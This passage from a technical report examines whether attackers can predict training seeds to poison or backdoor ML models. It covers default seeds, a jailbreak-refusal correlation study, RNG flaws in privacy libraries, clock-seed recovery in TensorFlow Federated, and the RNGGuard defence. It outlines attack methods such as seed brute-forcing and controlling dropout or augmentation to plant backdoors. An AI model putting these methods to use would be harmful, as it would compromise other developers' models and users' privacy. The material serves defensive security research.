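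Most code doesn't set a seed explicitly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) searched public Python files that use machine-learning or scientific libraries and found an explicit seed in 8,303 of them, about 2.7%. The rest use the library's default. PyTorch, TensorFlow and NumPy normally take their default seed from the operating system, which collects unpredictable events such as the timing of keystrokes, so an outsider can't guess it.

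Tools built on these libraries may behave differently. SBERT's *Training Arguments*, a documentation page for a library that trains text-embedding models, lists a default seed of 42 and no separate seed for the data. When no data seed is set, the program uses the main seed to sample the data, according to documentation quoted in a Hugging Face forum thread, *If I specify the set_seed in the trainer utility, does it also…*. A user who changes neither setting therefore gets a data order that depends on a published seed.

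Knowledge of the training run matters most when a victim fine-tunes a public model on a dataset from a single supplier. The supplier knows the starting weights and the exact number of training examples. If the victim keeps the default seed, the supplier may be able to work out the order of those examples before releasing the data. The supplier would still be unsure of the victim's batch size, number of epochs and software version, though many users copy these from a published example.

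Guessing the seed helps less when the attacker poisons a large web dataset. The shuffle also depends on the number of examples, and the attacker doesn't know how many images the victim will download or keep after filtering. In the older dataset with the changed images, about 400,000 of the original 3.3 million were no longer online. So even if the victim always used seed 42, the attacker couldn't predict the data order, but might still be able to predict the initial weights.

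Even an unpredictable seed can be recovered if the range of possible seeds is small. The version of Keras built into TensorFlow draws its default seed from the numbers between 1 and one billion. An attacker who must guess once, before training starts, has a one-in-a-billion chance, but one who can observe some of the random numbers during training can try every seed until the output matches. Holohan gives the same warning about 32-bit seeds, of which there are about 4.3 billion.

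### Seeds published after training

Some developers publish the seed, code, data order and saved checkpoints of a finished model so that others can study it. Publishing these can't help anyone poison that model, because its data is already fixed, but it could help an attacker poison a later run if the developer reuses the seed and changes little else. A developer can avoid this and still let others repeat the run by using a new seed for each run and publishing it only after training ends. Holohan recommends letting NumPy draw a 128-bit seed from the operating system and then saving it.

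A published seed may also reveal less than it seems to. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the training of a 1-billion-parameter model from DataDecide, a family of open language models, using its published seed, code and data. The initial weights matched the original's bit for bit. Dropout was off, so the seed controlled all the deliberate randomness.

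They made two such copies, then gave the original and both copies the same safety training. For each of 3,212 prompts designed to get around that training, they measured how often each model failed to refuse. The table shows the correlation of these rates between models, corrected for sampling noise. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

| What the two models had in common | Correlation |
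|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.985 |
| The same data and seed, in separate runs | 0.844 |
| The same data, with different seeds | 0.814 |

Sharing a seed closed only about 18% of the gap between separate runs with different seeds and a single shared run. Sharing only the initial weights or only the data order made no measurable difference. Chang and colleagues trained the two same-seed copies on the same kind of hardware, yet the copies had a correlation of only 0.851 with each other, so different equipment explains little of the divergence. Small hardware-level differences within each run seem to have been enough to cause it.

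An attacker who knew this seed and repeated the whole run would have predicted the original model's refusals only slightly better than one who used a new seed. The experiment covers a single seed and measures refusals, not poisoning. The result matters for attacks whose success varies from run to run, because knowing the seed was supposed to help those attacks.

Older measurements on other tasks gave similar results. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020), Morin and Willetts fixed the initial weights and batch order of image classifiers and let only the GPU effects vary. The standard deviation of the test loss was still more than 80% of its usual size. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), which describes an industry test of training speed, reports that the number of epochs a program learning to play Go needed to reach the same skill varied widely, even with a fixed seed.

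Fully deterministic training, like DeepSeek-V4's, removes this obstacle for an attacker who has the right hardware, so it becomes more important to keep the seed secret until the data is fixed.

### Weaknesses in the libraries

*One RNG to Rule Them All* is the most detailed examination of how libraries generate random numbers. In it, Prabhu and colleagues audited 13 machine-learning frameworks and related libraries. They consider attackers who exploit existing weaknesses, such as a constant seed, and attackers who tamper with the software supply chain, for example by getting the victim to install a malicious version of a library. Both kinds of attacker want to damage the model's accuracy, privacy or fairness without anyone noticing.

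According to research that Prabhu and colleagues review, an attacker who controls random choices in training can make a model perform badly on chosen classes by deciding which units dropout switches off, or plant a backdoor by controlling augmentation. *DiffusionHijack* (2026) describes how a compromised random number generator could reach a victim through a poisoned package, an altered software container or a modified script. The paper concerns programs that generate images, but training programs depend on the same kinds of package.

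Prabhu and colleagues also link knowledge of the seed to the data-ordering attack and similar work. Knowing the seed isn't enough for those attacks, however, because the attacker must also choose the data order or the weights. The paper doesn't test whether knowing the seed makes poisoned data more effective.

The audit's most serious findings concern differentially private training, whose guarantee fails if the attacker can predict the noise. A cryptographically secure generator prevents this, because nobody can work out its next output from earlier ones. Of the six libraries that add such noise, only two offer one:

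| Library | Source of the noise |
|---|---|
| Opacus | ordinary generator by default, with a secure option |
| Diffprivlib | secure source available |
| TensorFlow Privacy | ordinary generator, in some methods seeded from the clock |
| JAX Privacy | ordinary generator, with a seed the user must supply |
| FedML-AI | ordinary generator, which the user can't change without editing the code |
| TensorFlow Federated | ordinary generator, seeded from the clock |

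The secure option in Opacus relies on a package that nobody has updated since 2021 and that doesn't work with current versions without extra effort.

An attacker might recover the seed in TensorFlow Federated, which supports federated learning. In federated learning, many participants (called clients) train a shared model by sending updates to a server. The server adds noise from a generator seeded with its start time in microseconds, and increases the seed by a fixed rule each round. A client who knows the start time to within ten seconds has only ten million seeds to try. Prabhu and colleagues present this as a way to remove the noise and expose other clients' data. It might also help with poisoning. A client who found the seed would know the next round's noise before sending its update, which would make this a real case of public randomness.

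### RNGGuard

Prabhu and colleagues built a tool called RNGGuard to correct these weaknesses without waiting for each library's developers to fix them. It analyses a library's source code to find every function that depends on random numbers. It then replaces those functions in memory with its own versions when the victim's program runs. The victim only has to load RNGGuard before the library.

In static mode, RNGGuard supplies a generator seeded by the operating system whenever the program hasn't specified one, and uses a cryptographically secure generator for private training. In dynamic mode, it also tests whether samples of 100 random numbers follow the expected distribution, such as a bell curve. It issues a warning if a deviation at least as large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

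Prabhu and colleagues measured how much RNGGuard slowed the training of a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with PyTorch. One epoch of ordinary training took 15 seconds without RNGGuard, 22 in static mode and 132 in dynamic mode. With differentially private training, the time rose from 55 seconds to 571 when the program stopped for every test. Running the tests alongside the training reduced this to 374 seconds, and testing only every tenth sequence reduced it to 108.

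They also tested RNGGuard against a simple attack that replaced normally distributed initial weights with uniformly distributed ones. RNGGuard detected the change in both modes and restored the correct function. A careful attacker would be harder to catch in dynamic mode, because a generator with a seed the attacker knows still produces numbers with the right distribution, and no test of the distribution can expose it. Holohan similarly notes that the digits of π, which are predictable, pass standard randomness tests. False alarms are also a problem, because a sound generator will fail about one test in a hundred.

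Static mode is therefore the better protection against predictable seeds, and it has less overhead. It may make runs harder to reproduce, since a program that sets one global seed could receive a fresh generator instead. It also can't protect against someone who controls the machine and can switch static mode off.

### How surveys classify the attacker's knowledge

Surveys and papers disagree on whether a white-box attacker knows the training randomness, so readers can't tell from the usual categories which of these attackers a paper assumes. Prabhu and colleagues address randomness directly, classifying attacks by what the attacker compromises: the source of the seed, a library that the framework depends on, or the framework itself. Their classification doesn't specify whether a data-poisoning attacker learns the seed before or after finalizing the data. A paper could make its assumptions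 clear by stating which random choices the attacker knows, which ones they can set, and when they learn or set them.

### The search for real attacks

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used split-view poisoning by searching for domains that had changed owner and now served different images. In a dataset of 3.3 million captioned images, the only suspicious-looking match was a domain whose new owner showed an advertisement on it. They also compared the original LAION-400M data with downloads from April and August 2022. They found no match, but examined only a sample of a few thousand of the roughly 4.2 million domains that had at least one changed image by August. Neither search found an incident that could show what a real attacker knew about the seed.

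Even when an attack is confirmed, investigators might not be able to tell whether the attacker knew the training seed. Poisoned files and ownership records can show where and when the attacker acted, but not what they knew about the training. To test this, investigators would need the victim's data, code and original seed, and would have to retrain the model on the same poisoned data with many other seeds. If the poison worked in most of those runs, the attacker wouldn't have needed the seed. If it worked on the victim's seed and almost no others, the attacker either knew the seed or was lucky.
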